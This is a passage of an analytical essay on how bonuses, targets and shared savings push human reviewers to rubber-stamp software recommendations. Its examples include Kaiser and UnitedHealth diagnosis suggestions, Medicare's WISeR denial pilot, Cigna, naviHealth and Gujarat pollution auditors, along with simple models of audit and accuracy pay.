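In Northern California, doctors who refused to add a suggested diagnosis had to write a justification, which went to a trainer and then to a supervising physician. From about 2012, a regional team also reviewed the refusals. None of these reviewers had seen the patient. Doctors who added the diagnosis usually heard nothing further. When one facility wanted to stop reviewing every refusal, a manager objected that doctors who knew about the change would be "less likely to go to the trouble to capture the dx" (the diagnosis).

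Like the Polish job-centre advisers, these doctors had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with a suggested diagnosis, and some gave the same explanation repeatedly. One doctor complained that a suggestion about a patient's kidney disease had come back for what might be the third year, although the patient's specialist had ruled it out.

In Colorado, the suggestions came partly from doctors whom Kaiser paid to read patients' charts. The region's head of coding told supervisors that answering a suggestion should take no more than a minute, and that she could do "two a minute". She might contact doctors who rejected too many. By Kaiser's count, the programme sent 10,900 queries in 2014, which led to 9,432 addenda and $17.4 million in revenue. Doctors therefore confirmed about 87% of the suggestions, and each addendum brought in about $1,800 on average.

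In February 2015, after a meeting of Kaiser's coding leaders, the same head of coding told colleagues that "most of our addendums would not be considered acceptable" under the rule that a doctor must have dealt with the condition at the visit. A high rate of agreement would be expected if the suggestions were good, but this statement gives reason to doubt that they were.

### What Kaiser paid for

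One Kaiser facility offered a bonus for "addressing" more than 90% of the diagnoses that the software had found. It offered a second bonus, worth 30% of the annual payout, for reaching 98%, and an additional 2.5% for every half point above that. These bonuses rewarded volume, and much of the money depended on reaching the highest percentages. In 2013, Kaiser's Colorado region paid doctors a stipend for answering all their pending queries by the end of the year. The region estimated that $350,000 spent on stipends and chart readers had brought in $24 million over five months.

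Facilities also had money at stake. From 2012, 40% of the performance money for facilities in Northern California depended on how well they recorded four lucrative conditions, and 60% depended on how many old diagnoses they renewed. A doctor who refused a suggestion could therefore cost colleagues money.

The region also set a goal of renewing 99% of the old diagnoses on its lists, and reported 99.2% by 2012. Like the 95% agreement target in the earlier example, this goal could force doctors to confirm wrong diagnoses, unless approved refusals were excluded from the count. Many conditions go away, and one doctor said almost all the cancers he had been asked to record again had been cured.

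Some doctors were evidently aware of the financial incentive. Ronda Osinek, a coding trainer, told Kaiser executives in 2011 that more than half of the physicians said they felt "forced" to add diagnoses they had not considered, especially because they thought it affected their bonuses. Osinek had a financial interest in the lawsuit she later brought against Kaiser, but she gave this warning two years before filing it.

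### How many of the added diagnoses were wrong?

Kaiser's internal audits measured the error rate for diagnoses added by addendum, which is not quite the rate needed here. In 2015, auditors in Northern California examined more than 27,000 records with such additions and found that about 75% of the additions broke the rules. A second audit in 2016 found that about 60% did.

More than 17,000 of the additions in the first audit were for atherosclerosis of the aorta, a hardening of the walls of the body's main artery, and only 21% of those passed. Based on the published percentages, roughly two thirds of the other additions also failed, so this condition alone doesn't explain the result. However, the audits targeted a practice that compliance staff already distrusted, so the error rates they found may not apply to suggestions that doctors accepted during a visit.

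A diagnosis that failed the audit may still have been correct. For aortic atherosclerosis, the auditors judged that about half of the errors could not be fixed, for example because the doctor had written the addendum more than a month late or hadn't dealt with the condition at the visit. Many of these patients probably had hardened arteries. One Kaiser doctor called the condition "nearly ubiquitous" in patients of that age and clinically unimportant in almost all cases.

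A doctor reviewing a suggestion therefore had to answer two questions: whether the patient had the condition, and whether it had mattered at the visit. Software that reads an old X-ray report can help with the first but hardly with the second. In some messages, Kaiser told doctors only to check whether the patient had the condition and, if so, to add it to the notes. A careful doctor could follow those instructions and still confirm an invalid claim, so some of the failures reflect the question doctors were asked more than their incentives.

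The errors also came from older software. Kaiser relied on keyword searches and lists of rules, and by 2011 it was also using a program that analysed ordinary written language. A current AI model might detect that a patient had lost weight or that a cancer had been cured. But it might also write a more persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis, like the reasoning that misled Jain and colleagues' raters.

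### Separating the bonus from everything else

Kaiser's doctors faced bonuses, targets, reminders, rankings and a tedious process for refusing suggestions, all at once. No comparison group received the same suggestions under the same pressure without the bonuses, so the case can't show how much difference the bonuses made.

A comparison between regions comes closest to answering this question. A campaign to find cachexia, a severe wasting syndrome that often accompanies cancer, ran in Northern California but not in Southern California or Colorado. According to the US Department of Justice, doctors in Northern California added cachexia by addendum more than 120 times as often as doctors in the other two regions. Differences between patients could hardly explain a gap that large. But the campaign included an algorithm, messages to doctors and financial targets for facilities, and any of these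 might have produced much of the increase. Doctors complained that the algorithm was flagging people who were merely thin.

The work that follows a confirmation can also affect how often doctors confirm a diagnosis. Until September 2011, every Kaiser patient in Northern California diagnosed with aortic atherosclerosis was automatically enrolled in a programme to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which meant more follow-up for the doctor. When doctors objected to the extra work, managers ended the automatic enrolment. They also asked radiologists to mention any calcium in the aorta, so that the software would find the words it was searching for. Doctors in the region added the diagnosis by addendum 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012.

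By 2018, more than 40% of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California had the diagnosis, up from about 2% before the campaign, when the rate was similar to that in traditional Medicare. Removing the follow-up work suggests that doctors had been weighing the extra work that confirming a diagnosis would create, which is an assumption of the earlier model. It also meant that patients who really were at risk lost follow-up that might have helped them.

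Like the mortgage officers with monthly quotas, Kaiser's doctors were busiest near the deadline, in a rush that staff called the "dash for cash". The doctors added nearly three times as many diagnoses by addendum in December as in January. More than half of the December additions concerned visits over 90 days old, compared with 13% in January. Some of this would happen under any annual deadline, because unanswered messages pile up during the year.

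### UnitedHealth's checklists

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, employs about 10,000 physicians and has agreements with about 80,000 more. In *UnitedHealth's Army of Doctors Helped It Boost Medicare Payments*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Weaver, Mathews and McGinty (2024) describe the checklists of suggested diagnoses that the company prepared for Nick Jones, a family doctor in Oregon, before he saw each patient. The software wouldn't let him go on to the next patient until he had responded to every suggestion. Jones said the suggestions were often irrelevant or wrong, and that he had to look up one obscure hormonal condition on Google.

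Jones also told Herman and colleagues that he could refuse a suggestion but then had to explain why it was wrong, which took more work than accepting it. The two articles aren't independent evidence about the software, since both accounts come from him. But the arrangement he described is very similar to the one the government described at Kaiser, except that its suggestions came before or during the visit, when the doctor could still examine the patient.

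The Journal also reported that UnitedHealth's pay plans rewarded doctors for confirming diagnoses, according to Becker's Healthcare's *Sickness scores surged for UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage patients*. Nine doctors told Herman and colleagues that they received bonuses for meeting the company's expectations about diagnosis codes. A former surgeon at a Seattle clinic said the bonuses could reach $30,000 a year or more. He said he gave in because his partners would lose thousands of dollars if he didn't.

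The $10,000 bonuses that STAT reported in October 2024 seem to have rewarded doctors for seeing Medicare Advantage patients rather than for acting on suggested diagnoses. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth's Tactics To Make Medicare Advantage Patients 'Look As Sick As Possible'* summarises the article, whose headline ties the bonuses to visits with these patients and whose opening describes managers urging doctors to see more of them. A bonus for visits doesn't favour confirming a diagnosis over refusing it, but it gives the software more chances to suggest diagnoses, and it leaves less time for each visit if doctors fit more patients into the same day.

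The Journal analyzed data from 2019 to 2022 and found that patients' risk scores rose by an average of 55% in their first year after moving from traditional Medicare to UnitedHealth's plans and seeing its doctors. Becker's Healthcare puts the industry average at 30%. Part of any such rise is legitimate, because traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for services, which gives them less reason to record every illness. The gap between 55% and 30% is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect the software, the training, the pay or differences between patients.

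UnitedHealth told STAT that its doctors make independent clinical decisions and that it expects them to document patients' conditions accurately and completely. It declined to answer questions about bonuses. The company told the Journal that its practices led to more accurate diagnoses and better care. The doctors who spoke to reporters may also be unrepresentative, since people who leave a company and then talk to the press tend to be unhappy with it.

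The majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee examined more than 50,000 pages of documents that UnitedHealth had provided, and published *How UnitedHealth Group Puts the Risk in Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment* on 12 January 2026. The staff concluded that the company appeared to be gaming the payment system, according to *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth's Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The report also describes a large workforce that finds diagnoses with help from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used 'Aggressive' Medicare Strategy* (2026).

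An automatically entered diagnosis of alcohol dependence could stay with a patient permanently if the doctor does not replace it with a more suitable one, because the company tells doctors to record past dependence as "in remission". A doctor who does nothing confirms the diagnosis, so disagreeing takes effort even for a reviewer with no bonus or quota.

UnitedHealth rejected the report's description of its practices and said government audits had shown that its programmes met regulatory standards, according to Healthcare Dive.

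### Paying doctors to consider a suggestion

Some of these payments did not require doctors to confirm a diagnosis. Colorado's stipend was for answering queries, and its term "addressing" a diagnosis could include rejecting it. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth pays outside doctors to assess patients for certain diseases, which is different from paying them to find those diseases. An insurer can reasonably argue that such payments pay doctors to consider a diagnosis, since a doctor who looks into a suggestion and rejects it earns the money as much as one who accepts it.

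In the earlier model, a payment like this isn't a confirmation bonus, because the doctor keeps it after an override. But doctors with a list of suggestions can often ignore them instead of confirming or refusing them. As an invented example, suppose a practice pays $5 for each answer. Confirming takes half a minute, refusing in writing takes four minutes, and the doctor values time at $2 a minute.

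| Doctor's response | Net gain with no payment | Net gain with $5 per answer | Net gain with $20 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suggestion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Confirm it | −$1 | $4 | $19 |
| Refuse it with a written reason | −$8 | −$3 | $12 |

With no payment, a doctor who thinks only of time and money ignores the suggestion, and no claim follows. If the practice pays $5 per answer, whether the doctor confirms or refuses, the same doctor confirms. A larger payment makes refusing more worthwhile than ignoring, but confirming is still worth $7 more than refusing, however much the practice pays. When refusing takes more work than confirming, paying doctors to consider suggestions can therefore produce the same result as paying them to confirm. Software that prevents doctors from moving to the next patient until they answer removes the option of ignoring suggestions without a bonus.

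Real doctors also care about their patients and their licences, and those who would give up $7 to keep a false diagnosis off the record will refuse to confirm it. For the others, the practice could remove the $7 advantage by asking for the same short explanation whether they confirm or reject the diagnosis. This would also make careless confirmations easier for an auditor to spot.

Paying doctors to consider a suggested diagnosis also amounts to paying them to confirm it if managers judge the payments by revenue. Kaiser's Colorado region tracked how many diagnoses each doctor added and how much money they brought in. A doctor who rejected every suggestion with good reason would have qualified for a stipend for answering but still looked like a poor performer by those measures.

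### Limits on chart reviews

American regulators have mostly tried to change what insurers can claim. KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* reports that on 26 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed restricting chart reviews. In these reviews, insurers search patients' records for further diagnoses. In 2019, the health department's inspector general found that more than 99% of the chart reviews it examined added diagnoses. Insurers received an estimated $6.7 billion for 2017 from diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews, with no record of any service for them.

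These figures show that the reviews almost never removed a diagnosis, although old records must contain some mistaken ones that a search could find. They do not measure how many of the added diagnoses were false.

CMS had drafted a similar restriction in January 2014 but dropped it within months, after the industry protested. The agency promised a decision on the new proposal by early April 2026. Spencer Perlman, a health policy analyst, told the reporters that CMS often retreats partway, such as by phasing in a change over several years. According to a legal overview on Mondaq, a group of senators from both parties backed a bill, the NO UPCODE Act, on 30 March and called for payments to exclude diagnoses from all chart reviews and from health risk assessments.

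The inspector general has also issued compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage insurers and the doctors who work with them. According to its overview, the guidance offers advice on running an effective compliance programme and reducing risks. Kaiser already had such a programme, with written rules and annual audits that found the problem. By the government's account, it corrected the specific errors the audits identified but kept submitting similar ones.

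Changing how much Medicare pays for a diagnosis seems to affect how often doctors make it. Medicare stopped paying extra for dementia in 2014, partly because of concern about exaggerated diagnoses, and started again in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare, according to research cited in the Senate report. The company Truveta found, in an analysis for STAT, that testing for vascular disease and diagnoses of it more than doubled between 2018 and 2023 among patients aged 50 and over. Both fell in spring 2024, after Medicare eliminated a lucrative code for one form of the disease. Neither analysis separates the effect of doctors' own pay from the effect of insurers' suggestions and pressure.

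Insurers can respond to a payment change by suggesting other diagnoses. When Medicare stopped paying extra for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, Kaiser's Colorado region began suggesting respiratory failure and the obesity-related breathing disorder for patients on oxygen, according to the government. Restricting chart reviews might similarly lead insurers to make more of their suggestions to doctors during visits. Doctors could then examine the patient before answering, but the restriction would not make it easier for them to refuse.

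## What happens when those who review automated denials earn more from denials?

In a pilot that began on 1 January 2026, Medicare pays private companies more when they refuse a treatment. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to traditional Medicare, where doctors rarely needed advance approval for treatments. The treatments under review include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations.

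A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve a treatment request by itself, but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal.

If the software approves the easy cases and sends clinicians the ones it would deny, the clinicians mostly confirm or override proposed denials, and the company's share of the savings works like a bonus for confirming them. It is unclear how closely the work fits this description. Clinicians may see a recommendation, a score or only the patient's file. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, says little is known about the companies'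 AI systems.

### How Medicare calculates the payment

CMS bases the companies' pay on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the details. For each refusal that stands,

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is what Medicare usually pays in that area when a patient has the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

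Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 3%, the figure CMS uses as an illustration. The company's share is $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $970, before any reduction for quality.

| What happens to the request | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| The company approves it | $0 |
| The company refuses it, with a top quality score | $970 |
| The company refuses it, with a middling quality score | $921.50 |
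| The company refuses it, with the lowest quality score | $873 |
| The company refuses it, then approves it when the doctor resubmits within 120 days | $0 |
| The company refuses it, and Medicare pays after a successful appeal | $0 |

The payment rises with the price of the treatment. With the same discount and a top score, refusing a $400 injection earns the company $97, and refusing a $20,000 implant earns it $4,850. The company therefore earns most by refusing the most expensive treatments, although reviewing them may take about as long as reviewing cheaper ones.

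Medicare's ordinary contractors have no such stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, not just guidance as the health department had argued, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, according to the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). The decision is about procedure, so it doesn't settle whether the payment leads to wrong denials.

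CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these treatments. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by treating more, and unnecessary surgery can injure people and waste money. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also points to earlier programmes that required approval in advance. Under one, half-yearly spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar programme for repeated ambulance journeys found no harm to patients' care or access to it.

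But Medicare's ordinary contractors handle requests under those programmes. The results are evidence that advance approval can reduce spending, perhaps safely, but not that reviewers need a share of the savings to do so.

### What a successful appeal takes away

A company loses its payment when a patient wins on appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists this among the safeguards against wrong denials, along with human review, audits and the doctor's right to resubmit a request as often as necessary. The doctor can also ask to discuss a resubmitted request with one of the company's clinicians.

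A patient can't directly appeal a refused request. The doctor first has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Before treating, the doctor must also warn the patient in writing if Medicare is likely to refuse payment. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment in order to appeal, and a patient who can't afford that risk may go without. If the doctor doesn't resubmit the request either, the company keeps its payment.

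Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, each worth $970 to it.

| Refusals overturned by resubmission or appeal | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| None | $97,000 |
| 10 | $87,300 |
| 50 | $48,500 |
| 90 | $9,700 |
| All 100 | $0 |

Approving all 100 requests would also have earned nothing. The safeguard takes back the gain from a wrong refusal but adds no fine, so a wrong refusal never leaves the company worse off than a correct approval, before other costs. In the earlier model, a reviewer who confirmed a known error risked losing more in an audit than the bonus was worth, whereas a WISeR company loses only the bonus on appeal.

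CMS points out that a company also pays for its own work each time a request is resubmitted, but can earn only one payment for that request. If each overturned refusal cost the company $100 in extra work, wrong refusals would stop being profitable once doctors and patients got about 91% of them overturned.

CMS also audits whether decisions follow Medicare's criteria and includes the results in the quality score. A poor score reduces a company's payment by at most 10%, which the company could recover with more refusals. For example, a company that makes 200 justified refusals at $970 each would earn $194,000. The lowest quality score would reduce that to $174,600, but 23 wrong refusals that nobody overturned would bring the total back to slightly more than $194,000. CMS can also withhold payments altogether or remove the company from the pilot. Losing six years of business would be a much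 stronger deterrent than losing 10%, but its strength depends on how many cases CMS audits and how readily it acts on the results.

No figures on WISeR appeals have appeared yet, but figures from Medicare Advantage show why a success rate alone would not be enough. When patients or providers appealed its refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of them, according to a July letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Government inspectors calculated the figure by analyzing requests from June 2024.

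Such a high rate suggests that many of the appealed refusals were wrong, but it doesn't show how many patients with equally good cases didn't appeal. If ten of 100 wrongly refused patients appeal and all ten win, the success rate is 100%, but 90 wrong refusals still stand. Appeals may be even less common in WISeR, because patients must have the treatment before they can appeal, whereas Medicare Advantage patients can appeal to get it.

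### Losing customers by approving their requests

Under WISeR, doctors and suppliers with a good record are exempt from the reviews. To qualify, they must make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved. The reviewing company may lower the 90% threshold but may not raise it. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the company earns nothing from requests made during that time.

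Exempting doctors from review when few of their requests are refused rewards careful doctors and saves everyone work, but it also gives the company a second reason to refuse a borderline request. A doctor with ten requests qualifies for the exemption with one refusal but not with two. The second refusal could therefore earn the company $970 and keep the doctor's future requests under review. An audit of individual decisions might miss this, since a borderline refusal can be defensible by itself. CMS could instead check whether an unusual number of doctors fall just below the threshold.

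### The first months of WISeR

CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about problems with their work. EFF obtained the letters through its lawsuit, and they became public on 27 October. The table follows Hanson's account of the letters.

| Company and state | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On 6 February, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
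| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was due on 5 January and still not working on 5 February | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | By 27 February, CMS had learned that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical, did not affect clinical review and followed from its late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | On 17 March, CMS described blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

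The other two companies are Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma, according to a list from WEDI (2025), a health-data industry group.

Most of these complaints are about delays and missing paperwork, which the payment scheme doesn't obviously explain. A company earns nothing until it refuses a request, so leaving 459 cases undecided brings in no money. A rushed launch is a more likely cause. The complaint about Virtix's denial patterns is more relevant to pay, but CMS raised it as a question and didn't say the refusals were wrong.

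CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its failure to meet the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Missed deadlines are easy to prove from a log, but wrong refusals are harder because somebody has to reread the patient's records and apply Medicare's criteria again.

According to records EFF obtained, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. EFF, which opposes the way the pilot works, thinks these figures support reports of unusually high refusal rates.

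A high refusal rate could also have more innocent explanations. CMS chose treatments that it considered prone to waste, so many refusals may be justified. Companies may also refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete, which was probably common while doctors were learning the new process. An independent check of a random sample of refusals would help to separate these explanations. A comparison with companies that review the same treatments for a fixed fee would also help, but all six WISeR companies receive a share of the savings.

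Innovaccer's behaviour also shows that the payment doesn't determine every decision. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was, even though those approvals would have earned it nothing. But it had few alternatives, since it could not yet review requests properly and may not refuse them without a clinician.

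Delays can harm patients whatever their cause. Washington's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to happen within about two weeks, Hanson reports. In survey responses that EFF published, doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts come from people with reason to dislike the reviews, and nobody has shown how many patients lost treatment they needed.

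WISeR may not last until 2031. In June, a House committee approved a bill to ban funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026. If the pilot survives, CMS might expand it to more services. An internal planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

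### What the clinicians earn

All these payments go to the company. A clinician on a fixed salary who overrides a proposed refusal might cost the company $970 and lose nothing personally. In its guide, CMS explains in detail how it pays the companies, but not how they should pay their clinicians or whether they may set targets for them. The agreements and applications that EFF obtained may contain more details. So far, no evidence has emerged that any of the six companies rewards individual clinicians for refusing treatment.

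A company that gets a share of the savings from denials can influence its clinicians without offering them a bonus. It can decide how many cases they must finish in a day, whether approving a case takes more explanation than refusing it, and whose contracts to renew. Suppose a clinician costs $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes to read a file properly. That reading costs the company $50, and if the clinician then overrides the denial, the company also gives up $970. Managers would notice these costs even if they never mentioned them to the clinician.

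Reviewers who care about patients or worry about their medical licence may resist such pressure. A company could also protect them from it by keeping revenue figures away from the managers who assess their work. One of the most useful things CMS could find out is whether the WISeR companies do this.

### Targets at Cigna and naviHealth

In two earlier cases in American health insurance, reviewers were under pressure from targets or tracking but had no known bonus for refusing claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed off the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and denied nobody care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients may still receive an unexpected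 bill when a claim is refused after treatment.

ProPublica followed this in 2024 with the account of a former Cigna doctor who said managers tracked her productivity and pressed her to decide cases too quickly. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. The doctor was reviewing recommendations from nurses rather than software, but her incentive was the same as under any quota.

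NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealthcare's parent, manages patients' care after hospital stays for several insurers. It used an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need in a nursing facility. STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. The company said that the prediction was only a guide and that it did not use the algorithm to decide coverage.

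Such a target limits disagreement much as the 95% agreement target in the earlier example did. Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target allows the average stay to exceed the prediction by at most 5%. The ten patients can stay a total of 210 days. If one needs 35 days, that leaves 175 for the other nine, five fewer than predicted. The case manager can override the algorithm and approve all 35 days only by discharging some of the others early, even if all nine of their predictions were right.

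Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley refer to the subcommittee's earlier investigation of three large insurers. It found ways employees "may have been pressured to hew to machine-generated recommendations", although each insurer insisted that people made all final decisions to deny care. It also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth.

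The government inspectors' later data showed that naviHealth refused such admissions for nursing-home residents nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the algorithm or of any target. NaviHealth may have handled different patients, and new owners usually change more than one thing. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare to explain the differences and to describe any policies that keep predictive software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

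### Rules against rewarding refusals

US law already forbids some pay that rewards denials. For disability claims, 29 CFR 2560.503-1(b)(7) bars employers' benefit plans from basing a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denying benefits. Another rule, 29 CFR 2590.715-2719, extends the same ban to most employer health plans.

These rules would clearly forbid a bonus for each refusal. They might also forbid a target for agreeing with the software if it mostly recommended refusal and a reviewer's job depended on meeting the target. A quota for finished cases is harder to challenge because it formally treats approvals and refusals alike, even when refusals are quicker. The ban on biased pay refers to individuals, so it doesn't plainly cover a contractor's share of savings, although a lawyer could argue that such a share violates the broader requirement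 that plans decide claims impartially.

The rule for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is broader. Under 42 CFR 438.210(e), a state's contract with a private Medicaid plan must ensure that nobody who reviews treatment has a financial incentive to refuse, limit or end medically necessary care. The rule applies to "individuals or entities", so it covers a contractor as well as the clinicians who work for it. A share of savings like WISeR's would probably break this rule. The contractor could reply that it earns money only by refusing unnecessary care, which is how CMS describes WISeR, but that defence holds only if somebody reliably finds the wrong refusals and takes back what the contractor earned from them.

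None of these rules applies to WISeR, which is part of traditional Medicare. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, describes WISeR's payment method as a departure from laws that generally restrict pay based on coverage decisions. The same company could therefore review the same kind of operation for a Medicaid plan and for WISeR, but be allowed to earn a share of the savings from a denial only under WISeR.

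## Which payment schemes give reviewers a reason to check?

Banning bonuses for refusals removes one reason to confirm refusals blindly, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to check them. The strongest field evidence that pay can give them one comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change how auditors were paid.

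From 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

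The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

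Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

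Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

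The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so it is hard to say which parts had an effect. The parts also depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win customers. Raising the fee also does little if the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings.

Accuracy pay was the only part of the new system that started later. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants in the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at that moment, so the auditors were probably reporting more honestly. But the researchers had also shown each auditor how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, and this feedback may explain part of the jump. Audit firms that worked under both systems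 reported more pollution under the new one, so more honest firms joining the new system can't explain the overall result.

Gujarat's auditors took their own measurements and had no AI recommendation to confirm. But under the old system, an auditor who reported that a plant was within the limit was more likely to keep that plant as a customer, much as a confirmation bonus rewards a reviewer for agreeing with the AI.

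### Audits with pay for accuracy

A reviewer benefits from checking when the expected gain from catching errors exceeds the cost of looking for them, as in the earlier inequality, e(aS − b) > λ. If the confirmation bonus (b) is $0.20 and the reviewer has $1 at stake in each audited decision (S), a reviewer who has found an error gains by reporting it only if the employer audits more than 20% of decisions (a). If the employer audits only 5%, S must exceed $4.

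Getting the reviewer to look for errors takes more auditing than getting them to report errors they already know about. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a check costs 5 cents, the employer has to audit more than 70% of decisions. Removing the confirmation bonus lowers that threshold to 50% and makes reporting a known error worthwhile at any audit rate. An employer with a confirmation bonus should therefore drop it before paying for more audits.

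The employer's choice of which decisions to audit also matters. Suppose the employer has the budget to audit 50 of 1,000 cases and uses 40 of those audits to examine every override. That leaves ten audits for 960 confirmations, or about 1%. If reviewers lose money for mistakes but earn nothing extra for right answers, the penalty for a missed error would have to exceed $19 to outweigh a 20-cent confirmation bonus.

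Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the submitted work, the cost of keeping reviewers' effort above a given level grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For simple schemes, such as a fixed sum per correct answer, the cost grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate, so an AI that makes a tenth as many errors requires at least ten times the pay. More elaborate formulas may slow this growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI is right in most of the cases they cover.

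The result generalises earlier work by Bastani and Cachon. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of that work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reports that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. In the earlier example, reviewers stopped checking an AI that made 40 errors in 1,000 cases. But if 32 of those errors are among 200 cases that the AI marks as doubtful, a check in that group is worth 16 cents and costs 5 cents, so the reviewer checks those cases and can catch 80% of the errors. The targeted bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested followed similar logic.

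An audit also needs a more reliable answer than the reviewer's. Holstein and colleagues suggest that performance pay is easier to introduce where organisations log individual decisions and later learn the outcome, and harder where outcomes take a long time to appear. An auditor who can see the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's confirmation may agree with them. Duflo and colleagues warn that even the Gujarat results could fade if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

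Cheaper forms of monitoring may not detect blind agreement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers two ways to monitor people who label data for AI companies: comparing their answers with an expert's, and testing whether their answers are consistent with one another. The consistency test needs no expert, but a reviewer who confirms every AI recommendation without checking would pass it.

### A reward for each verified error

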